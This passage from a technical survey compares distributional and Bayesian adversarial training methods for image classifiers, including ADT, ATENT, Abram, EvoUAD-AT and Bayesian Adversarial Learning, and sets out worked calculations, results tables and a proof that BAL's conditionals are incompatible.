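2. Average the gradient of the loss plus $\lambda$ times the entropy over $k = 5$ draws, and adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to increase the total. The entropy term rewards large $\sigma$ but penalises values pressed against the edge of the budget, where $\tanh$ squeezes many draws into a narrow range.
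3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there have been $T = 7$ updates.
4. Hold the fitted distribution fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the expected loss under it.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attack fixed in ordinary adversarial training, but it requires a compact search space, and a set of distributions need not be compact. Dong and colleagues proved a version for sets of densities that are bounded and equicontinuous, which roughly means that no density in the set has an arbitrarily tall or steep peak. A distribution that collapses to a point breaks this condition. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best distribution, but seven gradient steps only approximate it.

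With $k$ draws per step, the explicit version takes about $k$ times as long as PGD training with the same number of steps. The amortised version avoids this slowdown by training a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The generator can reuse what it has learned from other images, so one draw per image is enough. In the implicit version, the generator takes random noise along with the image and outputs a perturbation directly. This allows distributions of almost any shape, but their densities are unknown, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on the entropy instead.

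### What ADT gained

Dong and colleagues tested ADT on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 network, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and $\lambda = 0.01$. They ran six white-box attacks and also counted the images the model classified correctly under all six. In the results below, PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps, and feature scattering is an earlier variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-100 | Worst of all attacks |
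|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| ADT, amortised | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| ADT, implicit | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 68.81% | 37.40% |

The explicit version beat PGD training by 2.3 percentage points under the worst of all attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered images. The amortised version gained 1.8 points with a single draw per image, so the explicit version's extra draws account for little of the gain. The implicit version, though more flexible, had the lowest robust accuracy of the three. ADT also beat PGD training on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, by 27.13% to 24.49%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it won by 75.55% to 73.38% with a budget of 4/255.

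Some defences score well only because the attack relies on gradients that are misleading. Dong and colleagues checked for this with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Against the strongest SPSA setting, the explicit version kept 56.27% accuracy, compared with 54.37% for PGD training. Both figures are higher than under white-box attacks, as expected when the gradients are informative.

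ADT was motivated by the concern that training with one attack algorithm can leave a model vulnerable to others. Feature scattering and one-step training clearly show this problem, but PGD training does not. Accuracy drops by 1.1 points from PGD-100 to the worst of all attacks, both for PGD training and for the explicit version of ADT. If ADT's advantage came from generalising better across algorithms, its drop should be smaller. The results fit a simpler account, in which ADT makes the model somewhat more robust to all of these attacks, including PGD.

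ADT learned distributions that produced more varied attacks than PGD. In a test on a normally trained network, samples from the explicit version's distribution were 1.95 apart on average in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Two uniformly random points in the same budget would be about 1.42 apart, so both methods tend to produce perturbations near its edges. The explicit distribution was as strong an attack as PGD: it reduced the PGD-trained model's accuracy to 49.97%, against 50.03% for PGD with 20 steps. Dong and colleagues argued that training on such varied attacks makes the loss flatter around each image, and they measured lower curvature in ADT models. They also found that raising $\lambda$ improved robustness up to a point, after which further increases did harm.

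ADT's advantage shrank against a better baseline. PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under PGD-100, and the explicit version of ADT reached 55.01%. Both used a larger network, early stopping and a tuned weight decay. The 0.8-point gap is small, because sampling error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point on a test set of 10,000 images. ADT helped more when combined with TRADES, which penalises differences between a model's predictions on the clean and altered versions of an image. At the TRADES setting that most favours robustness, ADT raised accuracy under the worst of all attacks from 52.64% to 54.21%.

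Every attack in these comparisons stayed within the $\ell_\infty$ budget used in training, so the gains are not evidence of protection under other threat models. Dong and colleagues did not claim such protection, and they left training with other norms to future work. The six attacks did not include AutoAttack, so the results are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

### Sampling the exponential density

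ADT fits a convenient distribution to the problem whose exact solution is $p^*$. Langevin dynamics can instead draw approximate samples from an exponential density directly, since it needs only the gradient of the loss and not $Z$. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, used it in a method called ATENT. The version for $\ell_2$ attacks replaces the hard budget with a penalty on distance:

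$$p(x'\mid x,\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(L(x') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big).$$

The exponent is the loss minus a penalty weight times half the squared distance. The attacker in the DRO method of Sinha and colleagues maximises the same function when the transport cost is half the squared distance. That attacker uses only the point that maximises the function, whereas ATENT averages over the region around it.

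ATENT also has a setting that scales the noise in the Langevin steps. Multiplying the noise by a factor $s$ has the same effect in the long run as dividing the exponent by $s^2$, so cutting the noise to a tenth makes the density as concentrated as a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would. With little enough noise, the distribution collapses to a single attack. Against one type of attack, PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Jagatap and colleagues reported 57.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10, narrowly ahead of PGD training with early stopping (56.8%) and TRADES (56.6%).

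In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) kept the hard budget and derived the exponential density from Bayes' rule. Their attacker starts with a uniform prior over the perturbations in the budget and uses $\exp(L(\delta)/\lambda)$ as a likelihood, which makes the posterior exactly $p^*$. They acknowledge that this likelihood is not an ordinary model of noisy data. It also uses no observations of real attackers, so the method does not learn what attackers do. Ding and colleagues trained a single set of parameters by optimisation, unlike Ye and Zhu, whose 2018 model also gives harmful inputs exponentially more weight.

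Their objective is also different from ADT's. They minimise the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L]$, while ADT with an unrestricted family would minimise $\lambda\log Z$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L] + \lambda H(p^*)$. The gradient of ADT's objective is simply the average $\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\nabla_\theta L]$. Without the entropy term, the gradient has a second part, because changing $\theta$ also changes which attacks the attacker samples:

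$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta L\big] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}\big(L,\nabla_\theta L\big).$$

For the three perturbations with losses of 1, 2 and 3, ADT's objective with $\lambda = 1$ weights their gradients by 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while the objective of Ding and colleagues weights them by −0.05, 0.10 and 0.95. The negative weight means the trainer can lower the objective by raising the loss on the mildest perturbation, since the attacker then samples it more often and the worst one less often. This works only against an attacker who samples from $p^*$, because one who looks for the most harmful perturbation would ignore the mildest.

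They proposed a particle system called Abram to minimise this objective. Running Langevin dynamics to convergence after every change in $\theta$ would take too much computation, so Abram updates the attacks and the model together. Each of $N$ particles is a candidate perturbation that follows Langevin dynamics and reflects off the edge of the budget. $\theta$ moves down the gradient above, with averages over the particles in place of the exact expectation and covariance.

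The 2024 preprint by Ding and colleagues contains proofs of two results about Abram in continuous time:

- Over any fixed time span, the system approaches a limiting process as the number of particles grows. The limit is a McKean–Vlasov equation, in which the motion depends on the distribution of the particles as a whole. The bound on the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/d}$ when the perturbations have $d > 4$ dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3072$, halving the bound would take $2^{1536}$ times as many particles.
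- The limiting process converges exponentially fast to the unique minimiser of the objective. The proof requires strong convexity in $\theta$, along with conditions on the loss at the edge of the budget and on how strongly the gradient depends on the attack distribution. Ding and colleagues call strong convexity unrealistic for deep learning, and their worked example is a small problem with a squared loss.

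In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they used a version that needs less computation because it assigns one particle to each image in a batch of 128. Its covariance therefore compares different images instead of different attacks on the same image, which is a good approximation only if the images need similar attacks. They trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255, tested with 8/255, and compared the result with training on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

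| CIFAR-10 test | Abram | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 65.35% | 55.61% |
| PGD | 11.22% | 43.65% |
| Wasserstein attack | 58.04% | 55.30% |
| Sample from the Bayesian attacker | 62.52% | 55.83% |

Abram did better than the FGSM-trained model against the Bayesian attack it was built for, but that attack did no damage to the FGSM-trained model. Abram's lead there, as under the Wasserstein attack, reflects its higher accuracy on unaltered images. Abram did far worse than the FGSM-trained model against PGD, though the gap was smaller on the easier MNIST digits, where the version of Abram that needs less computation scored 95.86% and FGSM training scored 98.85%. Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram is less effective overall than standard optimisation-based methods.

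The training settings probably explain the poor result. Ding and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, at which the linear example above gives almost uniform noise. The sampling also added noise. With the published step size, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the budget is only 0.063. After projection onto an $\ell_\infty$ budget, about 86% of the values end up at the limit, in nearly random directions. If the code followed the published algorithm, Abram was training mostly on random noise, and its poor result is weak evidence against the exponential density, because the experiment hardly tested a version that concentrates on harmful attacks.

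### Distributions over features

Another way to reduce computation is to model attacks inside the network, where fewer numbers describe them. Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the one that created ADT, took this approach in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*. A layer of an image classifier turns its input into a stack of feature maps, each responding to a particular pattern. Their method summarises the feature maps of an attacked image by their means and standard deviations, then varies these statistics at random to imitate other attacks on the same image. The original version estimates how much variation is plausible from the intermediate images of each PGD run and from attacks saved during earlier passes through the data.

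A later revision replaces the random variation with an evolutionary search and renames the method EvoUAD-AT. For each image, the algorithm starts from one PGD attack and generates eight variants of its feature statistics. It also creates a reference image by taking one gradient step from the original to lower the loss, then ranks the variants by how far they move the model's prediction from its prediction for the reference. The top four variants guide the next search on that image, and the network trains on the top two. This search could also narrow to a single point, so the algorithm sets minimum values for the width of the search distribution, which serve the same purpose as ADT's entropy term.

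The method is not tied exactly to the budget, because altered feature statistics may not correspond to any image that the threat model allows, whereas ADT samples only allowed images. Dong, Qu and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of misclassification, but it applies to the altered features and not to all perturbations within the budget.

They evaluated the revised method with AutoAttack on ResNet-18, a fairly small network. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it reached 52.02% accuracy, compared with 47.68% for PGD training, 48.88% for TRADES and 50.34% for the best of the other methods they tested. They did not test ADT, so the comparison does not show which way of modelling the distribution works better. The distribution accounts for only part of the gain over TRADES. Adding the evolutionary search to TRADES raised accuracy to 50.49%, and the rest came from combining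 it with the altered reference image and a term that matches gradients between the reference and the attacked image.

In an ablation, they tested more directly whether variety among attacks helps. They replaced the feature search with several PGD attacks per image, each from a different random starting point, and measured AutoAttack accuracy and training time.

| Attacks modelled during training | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
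|---|---|---|
| One PGD attack | 48.88% | 2.58 |
| 3 random starts | 49.24% | 6.93 |
| 10 random starts | 50.43% | 21.99 |
| 15 random starts | 50.57% | 32.78 |
| Evolutionary feature search | 50.41% | 3.20 |

Additional attacks on the same image improved robustness by up to 1.7 points, with little gain beyond ten attacks. The feature search achieved about the same result as ten random starts in a seventh of the time, so its advantage is speed. Drawing the feature statistics from generic Gaussian distributions, which varies the attacks without regard to how harmful they are, reduced accuracy to between 43.29% and 47.86%, below the result for a single attack.

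The gains were smaller for larger models trained on more data. A WRN-70-16 network trained with the full method and a million synthetic images scored 66.25% under AutoAttack. That was 0.7 points above a baseline trained without the method and more than 7 points below the leading model on RobustBench.

Dong, Qu and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 models on attacks larger than those used in training. When EvoUAD-AT and TRADES were both trained with a budget of 8/255, EvoUAD-AT was more accurate at every tested budget up to 14/255, but TRADES was 0.76 percentage points more accurate at 16/255. When both were trained at 16/255, EvoUAD-AT was more accurate at that budget, scoring 22.59% to TRADES's 18.70%.

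## Bayesian Adversarial Learning: the 2018 model and its flaw

ADT and its relatives put a distribution on attacks but train a single set of parameters. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu put distributions on both attacks and parameters. Their model, BAL, alternates between an attacker and a learner. The attacker randomly draws altered training data from a distribution that favours data with high loss under the learner's latest parameters. The learner then randomly draws new parameters from a distribution that favours those that predict the altered data well. The final classifier averages the predictions of several of these parameter draws.

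### The two conditional distributions

Let $D$ be the training set and $\tilde D$ an altered version of it, in which any image $x_i$ may have changed to $\tilde x_i$ but every label stays the same. The total loss is

$$L(\tilde D;\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid \tilde x_i,\theta),$$

and the cost of the alteration, $c(\tilde D, D)$, is the sum of the squared distances $\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|_2^2$. BAL consists of one conditional distribution for the attacker and one for the learner:

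$$p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\;\propto\;\exp\{L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha\,c(\tilde D,D)\},$$

$$p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\;\propto\;\exp\{-L(\tilde D;\theta)\}\;p(\theta).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model penalises distance from the original image. Moving an image by a length of 0.1 incurs a penalty of $0.01\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 98$ the loss must rise by about 1 for the moved image to have the same density as the original.

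Since $\exp(-L)$ is the probability of the labels given the altered images, the learner's distribution is the posterior we would get if the altered images were the real training set. Neither the clean images nor the attacker's method appears in the formula for this distribution.

The attacker's distribution closely resembles those in the methods above. Its exponent is the function that the attacker in Sinha and colleagues' method maximises, where $\alpha$ weights the transport penalty, and ATENT later sampled from the same density. If both sides always chose their most probable move instead of sampling, BAL would alternate between finding the best penalised attack and fitting the parameters to it. That procedure is close to adversarial training, which takes only one gradient step on the parameters before attacking again.

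### The sampling algorithm

In its ideal form, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from some parameter setting $\theta^{(0)}$.
2. Draw an altered data set $\tilde D^{(t)}$ from the attacker's distribution, given $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
3. Draw new parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ from the learner's distribution, given $\tilde D^{(t)}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, discard the early draws, and keep the later ones.

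This has the form of Gibbs sampling. To classify a new image $x_*$, the defender averages over the $T$ parameter settings kept:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta^{(t)}).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and five parameter settings give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the correct class. The average is 0.58, so the classifier predicts the correct class even though two of the five settings would have been wrong. The classifier does not use the attack distribution at this stage. It processes the image as received, without inferring how an attacker may have changed it.

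Neither draw is feasible for a neural network, so Ye and Zhu approximated both with Langevin dynamics. The attacker's update for one image is

$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\nabla_{\tilde x}\,\ell(\tilde x;\theta)-2\alpha(\tilde x-x)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that image and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pushes the image towards a higher loss, and the cost pulls it back towards the original. Altering the whole training set between parameter updates would take too long, so the algorithm updates only a mini-batch of images at a time.

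The parameter update also follows a noisy gradient, but towards a lower loss. Network parameters are strongly correlated, which makes a simple sampler explore slowly. Ye and Zhu therefore used an adaptive version that rescales each parameter's step using an estimate of its usual gradient size.

### How far the attacks reach

With $\alpha$ fixed, BAL has a single attack distribution, not the distribution over processes that Ye and Zhu claimed. The loss and the cost are both sums over images, so the attacker's density is a product:

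$$p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\tilde x_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Given $\theta$, the attacker alters each image independently by the same known process. A prior on $\alpha$ would have added the missing level, since all the images would then share one unknown attacker strength. The random $\theta$ makes the altered images depend on one another, but it represents uncertainty about the model, not the attacker.

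An independent calculation for a linear loss gives an idea of how strong these attacks are. Let $g$ be the gradient at the clean image and $\delta=\tilde x-x$ the change. Completing the square gives

$$g\cdot\delta-\alpha\|\delta\|_2^2=-\alpha\Big\|\delta-\frac{g}{2\alpha}\Big\|_2^2+\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The attack is therefore Gaussian, with mean $g/(2\alpha)$ and variance $1/(2\alpha)$ for each pixel value. The mean is the shift that Sinha and colleagues' attacker would choose with penalty weight $\gamma=\alpha$. BAL adds noise to this shift in every direction.

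A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, here scaled between 0 and 1. If the gradient is negligible and $\alpha = 98$, each value changes by an amount with a standard deviation of $1/14$, or about 18 levels out of 255. The expected squared distance is $784/196 = 4$. The distance is usually close to 2.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, because the random variation in so many values mostly averages out.

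So $\alpha$ acts as a soft budget. The density is positive at every distance, but only about one draw in 20,000 lies further than 2.2 from the original, and draws beyond 2.5 practically never occur. Ye and Zhu argued that the uncertainty in their model helps account for attackers stronger than the point estimate, but a fixed $\alpha$ hardly does this for distance. If $\alpha$ were either 98 or 24.5 with equal probability, the attacks on every image would cluster around 2.0 in the first case and 4.0 in the second, and a substantial share of the training would be against the stronger attacker.

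Distance also predicts harm poorly, because most of it comes from noise. The table below is for a gradient of length 5, without limits on pixel values. A "direct attack" is a perturbation along the gradient, with length equal to the typical distance.

| $\alpha$ | Typical distance | Length of mean shift | Average rise in loss | Rise from a direct attack | Draws that lower the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
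| 24.5 | 4.0 | 0.102 | 0.51 | 20 | 24% |
| 98 | 2.0 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 10 | 36% |
| 392 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 5 | 43% |

At $\alpha=98$, over a third of the attacker's draws make the image easier to classify. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, but it shrinks the shift faster, in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ enough to make the noise and the shift equal in length would require a typical distance of $784/5$, or about 157, but two such images can be at most 28 apart.

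Stopping the Langevin chain early would not help either. At the start of a run, the shift grows in proportion to the running time and the noise in proportion to its square root, so the noise is larger relative to the shift in short runs. Multiplying the attacker's whole exponent by a constant $k$ would help, because it divides the variance by $k$ and leaves the shift unchanged. With $\alpha=2.5$, the shift has length 1, and $k\approx157$ would reduce the noise to the same length. This corresponds to a much smaller entropy weight in ADT.

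Real losses are curved, which helps BAL. In a direction where the loss has second derivative $h$, the attacks have variance $1/(2\alpha-h)$, so they spread further in directions where the loss curves upwards. With $\alpha=98$, however, this effect is large only when $h$ approaches 196.

### The experiments and the reviews

Ye and Zhu tested BAL on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing, and on traffic-sign recognition, and reported that it outperformed existing adversarial training methods. The NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* suggest that the gains were small. One reviewer called BAL slightly better than the baselines. Another pointed to two plots in which BAL did not do much better than the baselines and did slightly worse for small $\epsilon$. The reviewers read the submitted version, and the published one may differ.

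If the training attacks clustered at a single larger distance, one would expect a weaker result at small budgets. That result is not strong evidence of clustering, though, because ordinary adversarial training with a large budget also tends to reduce accuracy against weaker attacks. Small gains also leave the case for BAL incomplete, because Ye and Zhu motivated it by the danger of attackers who exceed the assumed limits, and the improvement should have been largest against those attackers.

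A third reviewer thought the results were impossible to reproduce because the submission did not appear to specify several settings, including the step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ and a constant $C$ that affects the noise in the parameter updates. These omissions matter more for BAL than for PGD training. Abram's published step size was enough to suggest that it had trained mostly on random noise. Without these values for BAL, a reader cannot tell whether the experiments sampled attacks from roughly the exponential density or did something much closer to plain gradient ascent.

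Ye and Zhu averaged over five samples and said that more would improve performance. A reviewer asked them to include results for other sample sizes. If the samples were independent, the standard error of an average over five would be 45% of the standard deviation between samples, and fifty samples would reduce it to 14%. But successive draws from a Markov chain usually resemble one another, so the real error is probably larger.

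BAL replaces the single attack with random attacks and the single classifier with an average of several, so any gain in accuracy could come from either change. One way to separate their effects would be to test PGD attacks with several sampled classifiers, and BAL's random attacks with a single classifier.

One reviewer's most serious objection was that the model's formula for the posterior over parameters relied on $p(\tilde D\mid D)$, which the paper had left undefined. The reviewer urged Ye and Zhu to state which distribution the algorithm was meant to sample from, and questioned whether the iteration was guaranteed to converge.

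### Why no joint distribution fits

Gibbs sampling relies on the conditional distributions all coming from one joint distribution. If they do, a draw from any of the conditionals leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and under mild conditions the chain converges to it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proved that BAL's two conditionals have no such joint distribution. The proof is by contradiction:

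1. Suppose that a joint distribution $p(\theta,\tilde D\mid D)$ exists. To agree with the learner's conditional, it must have the form $\exp\{-L(\tilde D;\theta)\}\,p(\theta)\,g(\tilde D,D)$, where $g$ does not depend on $\theta$.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed. As a function of $\tilde D$, the joint distribution is now proportional to $\exp\{-L(\tilde D;\theta)\}\,g(\tilde D,D)$, so this must be the attacker's conditional.
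3. BAL defines the attacker's conditional as proportional to $\exp\{L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)\}$. For the two expressions to agree, $g$ must be proportional to $\exp\{2L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha c(\tilde D,D)\}$.
4. That expression depends on $\theta$ through the loss, which contradicts step 1.

There is no contradiction if the loss splits into a sum $a(\theta)+b(\tilde D)$, because the constant of proportionality in step 3 may depend on $\theta$. But then a given alteration would raise every model's loss by the same amount, and training could not make a model more robust. The conclusion holds for any classifier whose vulnerability depends on its parameters.

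The contradiction arises because the loss has opposite signs in the two conditionals. A joint distribution assigns one density to each pair of a parameter setting and an altered data set. The learner's conditional in BAL requires that density to be high when the loss is low, while the attacker's requires it to be high when the loss is high. If the attacker also favoured a low loss, both conditionals would follow from the joint density $\exp\{-L-\alpha c\}\,p(\theta)$.

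BAL also ignores the information that the altered data carry about $\theta$ when the attacker looks at $\theta$ before making the changes. In a model where the parameters come first, then the attack, and then the labels, Bayes' rule would include the factor $p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)$ in the learner's conditional. BAL omits this factor and so treats the altered images as if they had no connection with the model. Arce and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by starting from a single joint model in which the altered input is a hidden variable.

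### What the chain settles into

The absence of a joint distribution does not stop the chain from converging. Suppose there are two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and two possible altered data sets, $\tilde D_1$ and $\tilde D_2$. The loss is 0.1 when the numbers match and 1 when they do not, and the costs and prior probabilities are equal. Given $\tilde D_1$, the learner picks $\theta_1$ with probability

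$$\frac{e^{-0.1}}{e^{-0.1}+e^{-1}}=0.711.$$

Given $\theta_1$, the attacker picks $\tilde D_1$ with probability only 0.289. Each round shrinks the influence of the starting point to less than a fifth of its previous size, so the chain converges quickly. But the long-run probability of each pair depends on who moved last.

| Pair | Loss | After the learner's draw | After the attacker's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
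| $\theta_1$, $\tilde D_1$ | 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.145 |
| $\theta_1$, $\tilde D_2$ | 1 | 0.145 | 0.355 |
| $\theta_2$, $\tilde D_1$ | 1 | 0.145 | 0.355 |
| $\theta_2$, $\tilde D_2$ | 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.145 |

The average loss is 0.36 after the learner's draw and 0.74 after the attacker's, and it keeps alternating between these values no matter how long the chain runs. In a valid Gibbs sampler, the two columns of probabilities would be identical.

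Without running the chain, we can show that the two conditionals are incompatible by comparing their odds ratios. Each odds ratio is the product of the probabilities for the two matching pairs divided by the product for the two non-matching pairs. The ratios would be equal if both conditionals came from the same joint distribution, but the learner's is $(0.711/0.289)^2$, or about 6, and the attacker's is about $1/6$.

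The distribution of the parameters alone is the same in both columns, with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each having probability 1/2. This holds in general because the attacker's draw leaves $\theta$ unchanged. BAL's averaged prediction therefore has a definite long-run value whenever the chain converges, but the parameter distribution it averages over comes from the algorithm rather than from a stated prior and likelihood.

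One candidate for the missing $p(\tilde D\mid D)$ is the long-run distribution of the altered data, which gives each data set probability 1/2 in the example. Combining it with the learner's conditional yields a valid joint distribution, the one that holds after the learner's draw. But in that distribution the attacker responds to $\theta_1$ by choosing $\tilde D_1$ with probability 0.711, which is the opposite of the attacker that BAL specified. No choice of $p(\tilde D\mid D)$ can satisfy both conditionals.

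Because of this, if 95% of the sampled parameter settings classify an image as a stop sign, the model does not imply a 95% posterior probability that it is one, even with unlimited computing time. A defender also cannot rely on the usual rule that today's posterior can serve as tomorrow's prior.

### The samples as a mixed defence

BAL's samples can still be useful as a collection of models trained against one another's weaknesses, since an image that defeats one model may fail against another. A game-theoretic measure of such a mixture is the highest expected loss that an attacker can cause when they know the probability of each model being used.

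Suppose there is one image. The attacker can alter it in two equally costly ways, $u$ and $v$, and the learner can choose setting A or B.

| Setting | Loss on $u$ | Loss on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

A defender who picks a setting at random for each classification does best by using A with probability 1/3, which makes the expected loss 0.67 whichever alteration the attacker chooses. With a flat prior, BAL's chain uses A with probability 0.41. An attacker who knows this can choose $u$ and cause an expected loss of 0.82.

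If both sides always made their best reply instead of drawing at random, they would cycle. The attacker would answer A with $u$, the learner would answer $u$ with B, the attacker would answer B with $v$, and the learner would return to A. The learner would then use A half the time, and an attacker who could choose freely would cause an expected loss of 1. BAL's randomness improves on that result but doesn't produce the best mixture. Its two conditionals aren't designed to find that mixture, so how close BAL comes will vary from problem to problem.

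A reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* had asked Ye and Zhu for a theoretical justification of the mini-batches, whose effect can be seen by extending this example to two images, each with the losses above. If the attacker redraws both images before every parameter draw, the chain settles on A with probability 0.387. If the attacker redraws only one each time, alternating between them, the probability is 0.353. In a valid Gibbs sampler, both schedules would lead to the same distribution, which is why updating part of the data at a time is normally harmless. In BAL, the distribution depends partly on the batch schedule. The difference is small here, but no general result limits it for a network trained on tens of thousands of images.

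### The parallel with Bayesian GANs

A similar difficulty arises in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other: a generator that turns random noise into synthetic data, and a discriminator that tries to tell this data from real data. *Bayesian GAN* (Saatchi and Wilson, 2017) put a distribution over the weights of both networks. It sampled the generator's weights given the discriminator's, then the discriminator's given the generator's, using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works with mini-batches.

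If the discriminator assigns probability $q$ to a synthetic image being real, the generator's conditional contains the factor $q$ and the discriminator's contains $1-q$. Suppose there are two generators and two discriminators, and each discriminator gives $q=0.2$ for the generator it has learned to detect and $q=0.8$ for the other. The ratio test above then gives $(0.2/0.8)^2 = 1/16$ for the generator's conditional and $(0.8/0.2)^2 = 16$ for the discriminator's. As in BAL, the two conditionals have no joint distribution, because a higher $q$ raises the generator's factor and lowers the discriminator's.

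The resemblance led to a dispute over how new BAL was. A reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* wrote that its Bayesian treatment was exactly the same as that of Bayesian GAN, which the submission had not discussed, and recommended a weak rejection. Ye and Zhu replied that Bayesian GAN generates samples from random noise, while BAL generates them from the input data. The reviewer accepted this as the only main difference in method, raised the score from 5 to 6, and suggested presenting BAL as an adaptation of Bayesian GAN to adversarial attacks.

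Another difference matters more for uncertainty about attackers. In a Bayesian GAN, each setting of the generator's weights defines a distribution of synthetic images, since different noise inputs give different images. A distribution over those weights is therefore a distribution over data-generating processes. In BAL, the altered images share no such unknown except the parameters of the model under attack. Bayesian GAN therefore matches Ye and Zhu's phrase about a distribution on the data-generating distribution more closely than BAL does.

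### Sampling attacks without the joint posterior

The inconsistency does not affect the attacker's sampling step, because the target density is well defined when $\theta$ is fixed. A trainer can use these samples as training examples and update the parameters by ordinary optimisation, without claiming to sample from a joint posterior.

*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) starts with a uniform prior over the perturbations in an $\ell_p$ budget. It uses the classifier to define an energy function, from which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates adversarial examples. Unlike BAL's cost, the budget strictly limits the distance, but it does not remove the problem of noise.

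*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) uses Langevin dynamics to sample high-loss examples and trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. It also suggests treating the attack's settings as unknown, with a rescaled Beta distribution for the step size and a Poisson distribution for the number of steps. These settings describe how the attacker works, which BAL with a fixed $\alpha$ assumes is known. To represent a single attacker of unknown strength, one draw of the settings would have to apply to a whole data set.

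## The attack as a hidden step in a Bayesian model

Arce and colleagues avoid BAL's inconsistency by starting from a joint distribution. In their model, a clean input $x$ comes from a distribution $p(x\mid\phi)$, and a predictive model with parameters $\theta$ assigns label probabilities $p(y\mid x,\theta)$. An attacker may turn $x$ into an altered input $x'$ before the defender sees it. This alteration is a hidden random step, and the defender averages over the possibilities, as with any unobserved quantity in a Bayesian model.

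Treating the attack as a hidden step leads to two defences. The reactive defence, applied at prediction time, works backwards from the altered input to the clean inputs that could have produced it. The proactive defence, applied during training, favours parameters that keep the correct label probable after an alteration.

### The adversarial channel

The attack distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, also called the adversarial channel, depends on $\theta$ because the attacker may know the model. In game theory it would be a mixed strategy, a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities. The defender has to encode all beliefs about the attack in this distribution, and Arce and colleagues describe several ways to specify it.

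The simplest channel adds Gaussian noise to each input value and represents no particular attack. A randomised gradient attack takes a step of fixed length $\epsilon$ that raises the loss $\ell$ and then adds noise:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x;\theta)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x;\theta)\|_2}+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

PGD can replace the single step. In BAL, one constant controlled both the harmful shift and the noise, and the noise was far larger than the shift. Here $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ are separate settings, so the defender can keep the noise small. The noise is added after the step, so the total change can exceed $\epsilon$. For an image of 784 pixels with $\epsilon=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the typical length of the noise is 1.4 and that of the total change is about 1.7.

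A mixture channel gives each of several attacks its own probability. The mixture in the image experiments, called MIX, only adds noise to the image with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it takes one gradient step to increase one of three quantities, each with probability 0.2: the usual classification loss, the loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, or the entropy of the model's prediction. Increasing the entropy is meant to make the model unsure rather than wrong.

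MIX samples a separate attack from the mixture for each image, so it does not represent a single attacker whose method is unknown. The prediction-time model also treats test inputs as independent once $\theta$ and $\phi$ are fixed, so it cannot use earlier inputs to learn how an attacker behaves.

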